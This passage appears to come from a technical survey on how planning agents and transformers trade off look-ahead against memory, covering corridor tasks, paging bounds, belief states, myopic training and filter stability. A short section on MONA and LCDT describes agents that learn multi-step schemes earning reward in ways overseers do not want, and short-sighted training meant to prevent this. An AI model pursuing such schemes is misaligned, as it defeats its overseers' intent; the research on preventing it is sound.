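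The recursion also shows when a myopic rule, which compares hₜg with c only at the current stage, is good enough. Suppose hₜg is the same at every stage. If it is below c, then R is 0 at the last stage, so it is also 0 at the stage before, and so on back to the first. If it is above c, then R is positive at every stage. In both cases the myopic rule gives the right answer, whatever the discount factor. The same holds if the need becomes less likely over time, because once hₜg is below c, it stays below c.

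Looking ahead changes whether a planner keeps a record only when the record isn't worth maintaining now but will be later. The corridor is an extreme case because the planner doesn't need the record for L steps and then is certain to need it.

Li cautions that this calculation values one record at a time, so it doesn't show how to share limited space among several. When memory is full, whether to keep a record depends on what the others are worth, and a record may be useful only in combination with another.

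### An exact test with six memories

Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Remember*, studied memories that share limited space, using problems small enough to solve exactly. Each problem has six memories and lasts nine steps. Each memory takes up one, two or three units, and the agent has room for three units. At every step, there is a query for one memory. If the agent has stored that memory, it earns the memory's value, which is between 0.5 and 1.5. Otherwise, it loses 1. It also loses 0.02 per stored unit at each step. The agent can recover a dropped memory only after a delay and with a penalty proportional to the memory's size.

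The researchers compared planners that search one, two or four steps ahead with the exact optimal plan over all nine steps. The planners know the odds of each query, but they stop at their search limit without estimating the value of later steps. In the stationary version of the task, the pattern of queries stays the same throughout. In the shifting version, about 85% of queries are for the first three memories early on, and the same share are for the other three later. The optimal plan starts making room for the second group before the queries shift. A third version keeps the shift and makes the penalty for recovery two and a half times as large.

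Two other policies don't plan. One ranks memories with a hand-tuned formula, and the other uses a small neural network trained on 80 separate problems to predict which memories will be needed. The table gives each policy's average shortfall from the optimum over 40 test problems.

| Policy | Stationary | Shifting | Shifting, costly recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step planner | 0% | 31.5% | 19.3% |
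| Two-step planner | 0% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| Four-step planner | 0% | 12.3% | 5.9% |
| Hand-tuned score | 2.0% | 11.3% | 6.6% |
| Learned score | 2.0% | 10.1% | 5.7% |

The one-step planner is optimal when demand is stationary, as expected from the recursion, but does far worse when demand shifts. It still makes the best choice for each step taken alone, and its loss comes entirely from ignoring how that choice affects later steps.

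Most of the improvement comes from the second step of look-ahead. In the shifting version, average return is 2.59 below the optimum for the one-step planner, 1.09 below for the two-step planner and 0.89 below for the four-step planner.

With costly recovery, the one-step planner's average return is 4.57 below the optimum, compared with 2.59 with cheap recovery. The lower percentages for costly recovery therefore don't mean that forgetting does less harm there. They are lower because even the optimal policy does much worse, with an average return of −27.03 instead of −11.13.

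The learned score did at least as well as four-step look-ahead in both shifting versions, without any planning when it acts. It works much like an end-of-search value estimate, since it sums up what tends to be useful later. But its inputs included the current phase of the problem, how much of that phase had passed and which group each memory belonged to, so the network could learn that the second group becomes valuable near the end of the first phase. An agent without such signals in its environment would have less to learn from.

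Kang and colleagues conclude that ranking memories by their long-run usefulness closes most of the gap, but the hand-tuned score makes this less clear. It uses only information from the current step, yet it also did better than the four-step planner in the shifting version, so predicting future demand can't be the whole explanation. The results table doesn't report how much results varied across the 40 problems, and gaps of one or two percentage points between policies may not mean much.

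The comparison between stationary and shifting demand is also imperfect, because recovering a dropped memory takes one step in the stationary version and two in the others. Part of the one-step planner's loss could therefore come from the longer delay.

The problems are also tiny. Kang and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard even for a single step, so no known method solves large cases efficiently. They had to keep the problems small to know the true optimum. With nine steps in total, a four-step planner looks ahead over almost half the episode, whereas an agent in a long conversation might look ahead over a very small fraction of the conversation. Kang and colleagues treat the result as qualitative and don't claim that the percentages carry over to larger problems.

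### Memory in language agents

Kang and colleagues also tested their learned score on LoCoMo and LongMemEval, two collections of long conversations with questions about what was said earlier. The agent could keep only a small amount of text, and it incurred a penalty if it used dropped text for later questions. Labels in the data show which passages each question depends on.

On LoCoMo, with room for 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words), the learned score retained 56% of the needed passages, the hand-tuned formula retained 40%, and keeping the most recent text retained 10%. On LongMemEval, with room for 1,024 tokens, the figures were 81%, 54% and 25%. One of the other methods, which included a language model's ratings of each passage's importance, retained 10% on LoCoMo, no better than keeping the most recent text. Kang and colleagues explain that a passage can be memorable in general, for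 example because it describes an emotional event, without being the one a later question is about.

These tests don't compare planners of different depths, so they provide little evidence about how look-ahead affects what a planner stores. The agent also sees the current question before it chooses what to keep, so part of the task is finding passages that match that question.

Zong and colleagues used a stricter test on the same two collections, in which the agent must build its memory before it learns the question. With GLM-5.3-Flash and room for 16,000 tokens, their pricing method answered 76.0% of LongMemEval questions correctly, compared with 34.0% for keeping the most recent text. Giving the model the whole history gave 88.4%. On LoCoMo, with room for 8,000 tokens, the pricing method scored 47.8 and keeping the most recent text scored 31.2, while the whole history scored 57.8. These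 scores measure overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100.

The pricing method can keep a passage, delete it, or shorten it to a summary, an abstract or a few keywords. Shortening lets an agent that isn't sure what it will need keep a little information about many things. When the researchers removed the shortened versions, accuracy on LongMemEval fell from 76.0% to 34.7%. An all-or-nothing choice, like the one in the corridor, can therefore make limited memory look much less useful than it is.

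### How much of the future is enough?

Computer scientists have studied a related question about caches, which are small, fast memories that hold copies of items from a larger, slower memory. Here, look-ahead means seeing actual future requests, not predicting them. With full knowledge of future requests, the best plan is to drop the item whose next use is furthest away when the cache is full. Without look-ahead, no deterministic rule for a cache with k slots can guarantee fewer than k times as many misses as that plan.

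Albers (1992) proved in *The Influence of Lookahead in Competitive On-Line Algorithms* that seeing the next l requests doesn't improve this guarantee. In the worst case, the visible requests are all repeats of the same item and don't help decide what to keep. If the window instead extends until it contains l different items beyond the current one, the factor falls from k to k − l, as long as l is at most k − 2. With ten slots, for example, seeing the next five different items lowers the factor from 10 to 5.

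The corridor has the same structure, because identical steps fill the planner's look-ahead window. Looking further ahead doesn't help until the window reaches the junction. A planner that treated the whole walk as a single step would need a depth of only two.

Look-ahead can also substitute for memory. Using two other measures of look-ahead, Breslauer (1995), in *On Competitive On-Line Paging with Lookahead*, found that an extra unit of look-ahead helps as much as an extra memory slot. Look-ahead helps much less when some items are harder to reload than others. *Online Algorithms for Weighted Paging with Predictions* (2020) shows that the worst-case factor for deterministic rules then grows in proportion to n − l, where n is the total number of items, so the window would have to cover nearly all of them to give a good guarantee.

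These are worst-case results for a setting where the agent can always reload what it dropped. If it can't, the loss may be larger. Zong and colleagues prove that when compression is irreversible, any method that can't see the future does badly on some sequence of events, even if it estimates the usefulness of each item exactly at every step. Over T rounds, its total shortfall compared with perfect hindsight is at least (T − M)/(M(M + 1)), where M depends on the share of space the agent aims to use. At the 80% target in their experiments, M is 2 and the shortfall is at least (T − 2)/6, which grows linearly with T. The loss occurs because the agent has to discard something before it has any sign of which item will matter. More look-ahead can't prevent this if the future is unpredictable when the agent chooses.

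### Planning as if one will forget

Kang and colleagues' results suggest that an agent does badly if it plans without considering how it will use memory later. *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs* (Cohen and Parmentier, 2022) seems to show the opposite. Its planner uses everything it has observed so far, but plans as if all its later decisions will be memoryless.

At each step, the agent has a full belief state b. For every action a that it could take now, the planner computes

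Q(b, a) = max E[ Σ γᵗrₜ + γᵀ⁺¹V(s_{T+1}) ],

where the sum runs from the current step, t = 0, to t = T. The maximum is over plans that start with a and then choose each later action from the observation at that moment alone. V is the value the agent could get from the final state if it could see the state directly from then on. The agent takes the action with the highest Q, makes a new observation, updates its belief by Bayes' rule and solves the problem again.

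Assuming that the agent will act without memory in the future makes the computation manageable. A complete plan needs an instruction for every possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the plan. A memoryless plan needs only one instruction for each observation at each step. Finding the best memoryless plan is still NP-hard, but for plans of 20 steps, the researchers' solver found it within an hour on 24 of 28 standard test problems.

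The memoryless plans were surprisingly good even without replanning. The paper reports that they came within 20% of the optimum on 60% of the problems, but its detailed results show 20 of 28, or 71%. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (van Zuijlen and Antunes, 2025) repeats the 60% figure. The true losses may be smaller, because the researchers measured them against an upper bound on the optimum. Memory clearly mattered on a few problems, and the worst gap was 122%.

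With replanning and a five-step look-ahead, the method matched or beat SARSOP, a leading POMDP solver, on 18 of the 28 problems. Increasing the look-ahead from two steps to five did not change the reported gap on 19 problems, reduced it on seven and increased it on two. The largest reduction was on a problem called "paint", where the gap fell from 100% to 60%.

The forgetful planner undervalues observations it hasn't made yet, because in its plans an observation can affect only the action at that same step. If the agent had to give up some reward to go and look at the cue, its plan would not count the cue's benefit at a junction several steps later. The planner can still use what it already knows, because every plan starts from the current belief. Once it has seen the cue in the corridor, a long enough plan includes the correct turn at the end.

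In the "tiger" problem, an agent must choose between two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Before choosing, it can listen for faint noises, at a penalty. Several noises together are much more informative than one, but the planner assumes that it will act only on the latest. It did worse than SARSOP on this problem, with a gap of 81.8% compared with 78.8%. The difference was larger on a problem called "parr95", where the planner's gap was 14.8% and SARSOP's was 3.3%.

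The two studies are consistent because remembering involves no trade-off in Cohen and Parmentier's method. The agent automatically updates its belief state after every observation, whatever its plan assumes about the future. A mistaken assumption can make the agent choose a worse action now, but it never deletes information, so the planner starts the next step with everything the agent has collected. In Kang and colleagues' problems, the planner's calculation determines what stays in memory, so an error at one step leaves the agent with less information later.

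The forgetful planner would behave very differently if storing its belief state carried a penalty. Its plans don't use the stored belief after the current step, because each later action depends only on what the agent observes at the time. The planner would therefore calculate that it should delete the belief as soon as it has a plan. When it planned again one step later, it would have only the latest observation to start from.

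## Why can a short-sighted agent still carry a long memory?

The planners in the corridor lost the cue because they used their own calculations to choose what to store. In most learning systems, training determines what is stored. If the training score covers the whole run, a system that predicts only one step ahead may still have to remember the distant past.

### From one step to the whole future

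Suppose a system watches a stream of symbols x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and carries a memory state Mₜ that meets two conditions:

- Update: Mₜ₊₁ = u(Mₜ, xₜ₊₁). The new memory depends only on the old memory and the newest symbol.
- Prediction: P(xₜ₊₁ | Mₜ) = P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) at every step. The memory gives odds for the next symbol that are as good as those from the full history.

Neither condition mentions anything beyond the next symbol. But the probability of a longer sequence is a product of one-step probabilities:

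P(xₜ₊₁, …, xₜ₊ₙ | history) = P(xₜ₊₁ | history) × P(xₜ₊₂ | history, xₜ₊₁) × … × P(xₜ₊ₙ | history, xₜ₊₁, …, xₜ₊ₙ₋₁).

By the prediction condition, these factors equal P(xₜ₊₁ | Mₜ), P(xₜ₊₂ | Mₜ₊₁) and so on, up to P(xₜ₊ₙ | Mₜ₊ₙ₋₁). By the update condition, Mₜ and the symbols in the sequence determine all the later memories. The product therefore depends on the history only through Mₜ. Since this holds for every n, Mₜ must contain everything in the history that helps predict the future.

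Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this result in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* by working backward from the end of the sequence. They call such a memory a belief state, meaning a summary that predicts all future symbols as well as the full history does. For an agent that acts, each one-step prediction also depends on the action it takes, so the result covers every course of action for which those predictions are right.

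The corridor becomes a prediction task if the stream shows L or R, then nine dashes, then the same letter again. What follows L differs from what follows R only at the tenth symbol. Until then the correct prediction is a dash in both cases, so a system that no longer stores the letter can still predict every dash correctly.

After the ninth dash, though, the memory has to distinguish L from R. The system computes that memory from the previous memory and the latest symbol, which is a dash in both cases. If the memories for L and R were identical after the eighth dash, they would still be identical after the ninth. So they must already differ after the eighth, and by the same reasoning after every earlier dash, back to the letter itself. The system therefore has to carry the bit through nine predictions that don't use it.

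The argument weakens gradually as prediction gets worse. Suppose the system's total prediction loss over one cycle is E bits above the minimum. Forgetting part of the letter's one bit of information adds at least that much loss when the letter returns, so the memory must retain at least 1 − E bits at every step in between. An average excess of 0.01 bits per symbol adds up to 0.11 bits over the cycle's eleven symbols, which leaves at least 0.89 bits in memory.

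The guarantee is much weaker for facts that rarely matter. If the letter returns in only one cycle out of a hundred, and a tenth dash appears in the others, forgetting the letter completely adds only 0.01 bits of loss per cycle, so a very good predictor could still forget it.

### What the proof requires, and how much past it preserves

The update condition is essential because, without it, a summary could meet the prediction condition without retaining the cue. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) cites an earlier result that good one-step prediction in a POMDP doesn't necessarily give good prediction over several steps. For example, a system that keeps a full recording and recomputes its summary from it each time could summarise the situation as "dash next" for nine steps, then look up the letter when it needs it.

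Predicting several steps at once doesn't remove the problem. *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation* (2026) distinguishes the smallest memory that predicts the next k symbols from the smallest memory that predicts the entire future. Only the second is sure to contain enough information to be updated as new symbols arrive. With k = 3, the smallest memory for the dashes needs the letter only from the seventh dash onward, but by then the letter can't be recovered if it wasn't stored earlier.

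The proof doesn't require a system to keep its whole past. *Computational Mechanics*, by Shalizi and James Crutchfield, groups pasts into "causal states", where two pasts share a state if they give the same odds for every future, and shows that these states are the smallest representation that allows accurate prediction. According to *What Is a Macrostate?*, any other grouping of pasts that predicts equally well must make at least the same distinctions. The system in the example has to remember which letter it saw until that letter returns. If the stream then draws a new letter, the system can discard the old one. It never has to store a past event that makes no difference to anything it will observe.

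An agent working for reward may need even less. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that predicting future observations is very hard when, for example, they are images, and that optimal behaviour doesn't require it. If no reward depends on a pattern in the wallpaper, an agent can ignore it even though it will reappear later.

### Why the planner and the predictor differ

The proof is consistent with the storage rule because different losses determine what the planner and the predictor store. Under the storage rule, a planner with a five-step cut-off drops a cue it will need at a junction ten steps away, because it ignores the junction when deciding what to store. The predictor looks only one step ahead, but training adds up its one-step losses over the whole stream, including the loss when the letter returns. An update rule that drops the letter therefore gets a worse score than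 one that keeps it.

The two kinds of system can also be combined. Suppose an agent has learned through training to hold the cue in memory, and a myopic planner with d = 1 chooses its actions. At the junction, the reward for a correct turn is one step away, so the planner can choose correctly by reading the cue from memory and comparing the two turns. It earns as much as a planner that can see the whole corridor, because the choice requires long memory but not long look-ahead.

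This works only if the agent receives the cue without effort, because a myopic planner wouldn't seek it out.

### Transformers can look back

Language models are a natural test because they are trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) at every position in a text, which resembles the prediction condition. However, nearly all large language models are transformers, which don't meet the update condition in the way recurrent networks do.

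At each position, a transformer computes internal values, called activations, in a series of layers. It keeps some of the results in a cache, and a mechanism called attention lets every later position use them. When the letter is about to return, the model can retrieve it from the position where it first appeared. The cache as a whole retains the letter automatically, much as a sliding window does, so the activations at the positions in between don't have to contain it.

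*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) proves that, on some streams, a transformer can predict every next token perfectly even though its final activations at some position are not a belief state. Teoh and colleagues explain that a model that can look up any past token doesn't need to compress the past into a compact summary at each step.

So the proof leaves open what a trained transformer holds at each position, and only experiments can settle it.

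### Belief states inside small transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which are machines that move at random among a few hidden states and emit a token at each move. Because the researchers had built the machines, they could use Bayes' rule to calculate the exact belief state after any sequence. They used linear regression to check whether they could recover those beliefs from the transformer's activations.

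One machine, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that Mess3 can produce form a fractal. The researchers found the same fractal on a plane within the transformer's 64-dimensional activation space, where it emerged gradually during training. It still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, but not when they shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence.

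Mess3 can't separate memory for the distant future from memory for the next token, because its next-token probabilities have much the same geometry as beliefs about its hidden state. A second machine separates them by emitting two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help the model predict the second, but the model needs it to predict the third.

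For this machine, Shai and colleagues found that the distances between the true beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in the distances between the transformer's representations of those beliefs, while the distances between next-token predictions accounted for only 31%. The model had therefore kept distinctions that made no difference to its next prediction. The researchers had to combine the activations from all layers to find these distinctions, because no single layer held the full pattern. The final layer, which only has to output the next token, represented it poorly.

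The result supports the argument on a very small scale. The machines had three to five hidden states, and the gap between a bit and its use was two tokens, although working out where each group of three begins can take a longer stretch of text. Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the model uses the beliefs they found to compute new ones. They mention a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit task without representing the beliefs linearly, so the task doesn't require this pattern, though training tends to produce it. A follow-up, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), finds that attention makes the model's belief updates depart from the ideal Bayesian ones.

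### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two reasons why a transformer's activations could contain information that matters later. With pre-caching, the model computes something irrelevant to the current prediction because it will help at a later position. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps the current prediction, and the same features turn out to be useful later.

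Training adjusts a network's weights by following the gradient, the direction in which small changes to them would reduce the loss. Because later positions read from earlier ones, the loss at a later token also produces a gradient for the computation at earlier positions, and this is the source of pre-caching. Wu and colleagues blocked that part of the gradient, so training no longer adjusted the computation at one position to reduce the loss at later ones. They call this myopic training and the resulting increase in loss the myopia gap.

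The first experiment used a task that should require pre-caching. The model reads a series of random numbers. At some positions it must multiply each of the last ten numbers by 10 and output the sum of their sines. At the others it repeats the current number. A two-layer network can easily compute one sine per position and add up ten stored results later, but computing ten sines at once is hard. The network learned the easy method with ordinary training, but with myopic training it did little better than always answering zero.

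A model trained in the ordinary way stored the sines even when the sum was needed at only 1% of positions, so any one sine had about a 90% chance of never being used. The model had no plan for any particular sine, but it stored them all because doing so lowered the loss on average.

Natural text gave a different result. The researchers trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that couldn't read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading them. Wu and colleagues conclude that small language models rely mostly on breadcrumbs. In the Pythia family of models, the gap between ordinary and myopic loss grew with size from 70 million parameters to 2.8 billion. But those models had already had ordinary training before the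 myopic runs began, so the results show how well each model adapted to the blocked gradient, not what it would have learned without the gradient from the start.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) later found a much larger gap in tiny transformers trained on 64-token extracts from children's stories. The losses in the table can be compared only within each task, because the sine task and the text tasks use different units.

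| Task | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| Sines, sum needed at 30% of positions (Wu and colleagues) | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| Sines, sum needed at 1% of positions (Wu and colleagues) | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| Web text, GPT-2 (Wu and colleagues) | 3.28 | 3.40 |
| Children's stories, tiny models (Rofin and colleagues) | 2.53 | 3.29 |

The gap of 0.76 on children's stories is hard to reconcile with the idea that small models hardly pre-cache. The two teams blocked gradients at different points, which may be part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues let later losses train the weights that turn an earlier position's activations into cache entries. Rofin and colleagues blocked the gradient after that step, so later losses could not train those weights. The myopic models in Rofin's study could still leave breadcrumbs, but training did less to make those breadcrumbs readable.

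Simple readouts could recover parts of speech and other grammatical features about as well from the myopic models as from the ordinary ones. But myopic training prevented memory that takes several stages to build. No myopic model learned an artificial task that required noting wherever a token followed an "A", which was useless at the time, and later using those notes to find which token had followed "A" most often.

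### Memory as a by-product

Rofin and colleagues add a third route, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so if it learns to compute a feature that is useful at some positions, it runs the same computation at all the others too. It can therefore store information at positions where training never rewarded storing it.

Researchers measured all three routes in a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. At any point in a game, some squares don't affect which moves are legal next. As expected, the loss on the next move did not detectably push the model to represent those squares, but the loss on later moves and circuit sharing both did. The model represented the irrelevant squares less accurately than the relevant ones, but still better than chance.

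For the same reason, information about the future inside a model doesn't prove that the model is preparing for it. Rofin and colleagues ranked features in Google's language model Gemma 2 by how much they affected later tokens compared with the next one. They also trained simple readouts to predict tokens up to five places further on. The features with the most effect on later tokens contributed less to those readouts than other features. This suggests that the model's apparent foresight comes from breadcrumbs, information computed for the next token that also helps predict later ones.

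How far ahead the stored information reaches also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on sequences from an artificial grammar held information mainly about the next few tokens. On a path-finding task, models held comparatively large amounts of information about tokens much further ahead, whether they were trained to predict one token at a time or several.

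### Training for a belief state directly

Hu and colleagues prove that training a transformer to predict several tokens at once doesn't force it to form belief states, just as next-token training doesn't. Suppose the next two symbols always match after some pasts and always differ after others, while each symbol on its own is a coin toss. A model that predicts each position separately gives probabilities of ½ for both positions in every case, and it can do this without keeping track of which kind of past it has seen.

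Their own method trains one network to read the text so far and another to read the end of the text backward. The model must use both summaries to predict the next token and the token just before the ending. An ideal model of this kind must hold a belief state, because it could reconstruct the whole missing stretch from the end backward, one token at a time. The trained model solved path-finding puzzles on which ordinary next-token models could only guess which path to take.

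Teoh and colleagues instead restore the missing update condition. Their method, NextLat, adds a small network to predict the transformer's next activations from its current ones and the next token. If the network succeeds, each position's activations must contain whatever else is needed to predict the next position's activations. The proof then applies again, even when the method predicts only one step ahead.

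They tested this on short stories by freezing each trained model and training readouts to predict tokens 1 to 20 places ahead. NextLat's activations gave the best long-range predictions, even with a training horizon of a single step. Models trained to predict eight extra tokens did well at short range, but their advantage fell sharply after that. This is close to a direct test of the proof, and as the proof suggests, a consistent one-step update preserved more information about distant tokens than a longer list of targets did.

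A test on taxi routes in Manhattan gave less clear results. Every model always chose a legal next turn. When two different routes led to the same junction with the same destination, the ordinary transformer continued them identically in 65% of cases and NextLat in 71%. With random detours, the transformer succeeded 85% of the time and NextLat 95%. But multi-token prediction also reached 95%, so the update condition wasn't the only way to get that benefit.

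At 1.3 billion parameters, one-step NextLat did not improve the average score on language benchmarks (58.79%, compared with 58.82% for ordinary training) and was slightly worse at predicting the next token. A transformer that can reread its text may not need the summary very often.

### Present and future compete for space

Storing information for later can make the current prediction worse. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) gave a transformer two computation steps for each token. One step writes the lasting memory and the other makes the prediction, and the model discards the prediction step's cache entries after 64 tokens. In models from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters, this lowered the loss by 0.042 to 0.068, with the biggest improvement in the biggest model.

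Some of that improvement came from the extra computation. A control model had the same two steps but used the second one for both jobs. Splitting the jobs beat this control by about 0.02 at every size. The competition between present and future therefore seems to be real but small, and the growth in the total gain comes from the extra step rather than the separation. Wu and colleagues found an effect of similar size in GPT-2. When a second model supplied the memory and the first only had to predict the next token, the loss fell by 0.02.

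The separated models relied more on their long-term memory than the control did. When Monea and colleagues limited that memory to the most recent 64 tokens, the separated models' loss rose 1.4 to 2.2 times as much as the control's.

### When training is short-sighted too

The proof depends on the memory being scored over the whole run. Training can also have a cut-off, and then, like the planner, it misses any benefit of the memory that comes after the cut-off.

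Recurrent networks, which update their memory step by step, learn by backpropagation through time. Each error sends a correction back through the earlier memory updates that contributed to it. Long chains of corrections take a lot of computing, so engineers often cut them off after k steps, which is called truncated credit assignment. With k = 5, the error when the letter returns can correct how the network handled the last few dashes, but not what it did with the letter ten steps earlier, so no correction trains the network to store it.

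The network may still remember the letter, because the cut-off limits only the corrections and the memory itself still passes forward across it. If some letters return after three steps, the network can learn to hold a letter that long. Because it uses the same update rule at every step, it may then hold one for ten. The memory may also contain a trace of the letter by accident, and the network can learn to read that trace within the last five steps. These two cases are the recurrent counterparts of circuit sharing and breadcrumbs. A learned value estimate that takes the memory as an input can also carry credit across the cut-off, as it did for the short-sighted planner.

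Myopic training in a transformer is an extreme case of short-sightedness because no credit passes from later tokens to earlier activations. GPT-2's small myopia gap is not evidence that the gap would also be small in a recurrent network. A transformer's cache keeps an entry for every token regardless of what training rewards, while a recurrent network has to fit everything into a fixed-size memory that it constantly overwrites.

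Some researchers want training to be short-sighted. Farquhar and colleagues propose MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", to stop agents from learning multi-step schemes that earn high reward in ways their overseers don't want. Training adjusts each action using only the reward for that step, which has two parts:

r = rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The approval has to come from the overseer's judgement of the action and not from watching how things turn out, because otherwise the agent could again profit from arranging future events.

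In the corridor, the agent gives up c in immediate reward when it writes down the cue, so training on that reward alone would teach it not to. If the overseer understands why the note is useful and gives it approval worth more than c, the agent learns to write it. The approval works like an end-of-search value estimate that a person supplies, so the agent learns to keep records the overseer expects to be useful. It doesn't learn to keep records whose use the overseer can't foresee, whether they would have served a harmful scheme or an ingenious solution.

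In experiments with language models on two-step tasks, agents rewarded across both steps learned to pass information from the first step to the second, while agents rewarded step by step did not. Farquhar and colleagues caution that rewarding each step separately removes only the incentive to plan ahead that this stage of training would create. An agent may still plan ahead because of a disposition it acquired elsewhere.

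*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* raises a related doubt about training with γ = 0, citing work by Krueger and colleagues in which short-term rewards didn't fully remove the incentive for far-sighted behaviour. It proposes changing how the agent reasons instead, so that the agent assumes its action has no influence on anyone's later decisions, including its own. Such an agent could look ahead to the end of the corridor and still see no reason to give anything up for a note, because the note helps only by changing which way the agent later decides to turn.

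## Does a longer plan need a longer memory?

Looking further ahead and remembering further back are separate demands, and many tasks require only one. They can seem to go together in the corridor because the cue is as far behind the final turn as the reward is ahead of the cue.

### How far back and how far ahead

*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) defines memory length and credit-assignment length separately. A policy's memory length is the smallest n for which its choice of action depends only on the last n observations and the actions between them. The credit-assignment length at a given moment is the smallest n for which the best action earns more over the next n steps than any inferior action. A task's credit-assignment length is the largest such n that an optimal agent encounters.

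The table gives their estimates for four tasks. In the third, a simulated robot learns its total score only when the run ends.

| Task | Steps | Memory length of the best policy | Credit-assignment length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive T-maze | up to 1,500 | whole run | 1 |
| Active T-maze | up to 500 | whole run | whole run |
| Robot control, score at the end | 1,000 | 1 | whole run |
| Robot control, speeds hidden | 1,000 | short | short |

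The passive T-maze adds a small penalty to the corridor for every step on which the agent falls behind schedule. Every good action therefore has an immediate benefit, and a myopic agent that happens to remember the cue can act perfectly. In the active version, the cue is one step behind the starting point. Going back for it brings no reward until the junction, so the agent also has to connect its first action with its last reward.

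Ni and colleagues trained some agents built on transformers and others built on LSTMs, the kind of recurrent network that Bakker used. A perfect agent scores 1 in both mazes, and the best memoryless agent scores 0.5. In the passive maze, the transformers succeeded at every length from 50 to 1,500 steps, while the LSTMs scored below 0.5 from about 250 steps onward. In the active maze, both kinds of agent failed at 250 steps. The transformers did better than the LSTMs at around 100 steps, and extra layers helped up to that length but not beyond.

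The passive maze shows that the transformers had enough memory for the active one, and they reached the junction. But they failed to learn that the detour to see the cue was worthwhile. Once the agent has seen the cue, a transformer's cache stores it automatically, so training only has to teach the agent to read it, but the cache doesn't help the agent discover that it should go and see the cue.

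The advantage in memory was also narrower than the 1,500-step result suggests. In a version with images, where the agent had to remember a colour, both kinds of agent did little better than guessing once the delay was well over 120 steps. Ni and colleagues used small networks and standard training methods from 2023, so the failures at 250 steps don't establish a limit on transformers in general. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* later made the test harder by chaining corridors together, so that an agent has to replace old cues as well as keep new ones, which neither length measures.

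### When old observations stop mattering

An agent with a long memory length may lose little by forgetting, because the definition counts any dependence on the past, however slight. If new observations keep arriving, they can make the old ones nearly redundant.

Suppose a machine is permanently in one of two states, and a sensor reports the correct state 75% of the time. One observer has early information that puts the probability of the true state at 90%. Another has none and starts at 50%. Each reading triples the odds of the state it indicates. Once the correct readings outnumber the wrong ones by five, which takes about ten readings on average, the first observer's odds are 2,187 to 1 and the second's are 243 to 1. The gap between their probabilities has shrunk from 0.4 to less than 0.004.

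This tendency of different starting beliefs to converge is called filter stability (a filter is a rule for updating beliefs from observations). If the gap between the beliefs shrinks by a constant factor with each observation, an agent can keep only the last N observations, assume it knew nothing before them, and still reach nearly the right belief.

In a longer run, the remaining error can add to the loss at more steps, but the window hardly has to grow. Suppose each extra observation halves the error, and the total loss over H steps with a window of N observations is H × 0.5ᴺ. To keep this loss below 0.01, N must be greater than log₂(100H).

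| Horizon H | Window N | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.0098 |
| 1,000 | 17 | 0.0076 |
| 1,000,000 | 27 | 0.0075 |

Doubling the horizon adds one observation to the window, so a planner that looks a hundred times further ahead needs only seven more observations.

Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, prove a result of this kind. They assume that each observation is at least somewhat informative. Formally, for any two beliefs b and b′ about the current state,

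‖Oᵀb − Oᵀb′‖₁ ≥ ω ‖b − b′‖₁,

where Oᵀb is the set of odds for the next observation that b implies, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. The constant ω is above 0, and it is ½ for the sensor in the example. The theorem compares the true belief, based on the whole history, with the belief an agent would reach from a uniform starting point using only the last t observations and actions. For a POMDP with S states, the expected difference is at most ε whenever

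t ≥ C ω⁻⁴ log(S/ε),

where C is a fixed constant. This holds whatever policy the agent follows and however the state changes.

Small errors in belief add up over a run, so keeping the total loss to at most ε requires a per-step error of about ε divided by some power of H. Because the window grows only logarithmically as the allowed error shrinks, its length is proportional to log(SH/ε). An earlier analysis had shown only that the error falls as a power of the window length. Golowich and colleagues point out that this rate would have required a window longer than the run itself.

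The theorem describes how the window grows, but its constants are too large for it to be much use in choosing the window's size. One version of the proof requires about 1.5 million readings from the 75% sensor to guarantee an average error of about 0.03, although ten or so readings are enough in the example.

A similar bound applies to planners that discount future rewards. *Near Optimal Approximations and Finite Memory Policies for POMPDs with Continuous Spaces* (Kara, Bayraktar and Yüksel, 2025) bounds the loss from using a window by the expected error in belief, multiplied by a factor that grows as 1/(1 − γ)². Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes this factor 100 times larger. If each added observation halves the error, seven more are enough to offset this increase.

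The corridor violates the assumption behind these results. Completely opposite beliefs about which side has the reward lead to exactly the same predicted view of the wall, so ω is 0. The cue never becomes redundant, so a window of any length retains nothing about the rewarded side if it falls even one step short of the cue.

Even weak hints would change this. If every stretch of wall had a mark that pointed to the rewarded side 55% of the time, an agent that had forgotten the cue but kept a tally of the marks would turn correctly about 84% of the time after 100 steps and 99.9% of the time after 1,000. The cue would matter less in a longer corridor, provided the agent kept the tally.

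### Counting memory in bits

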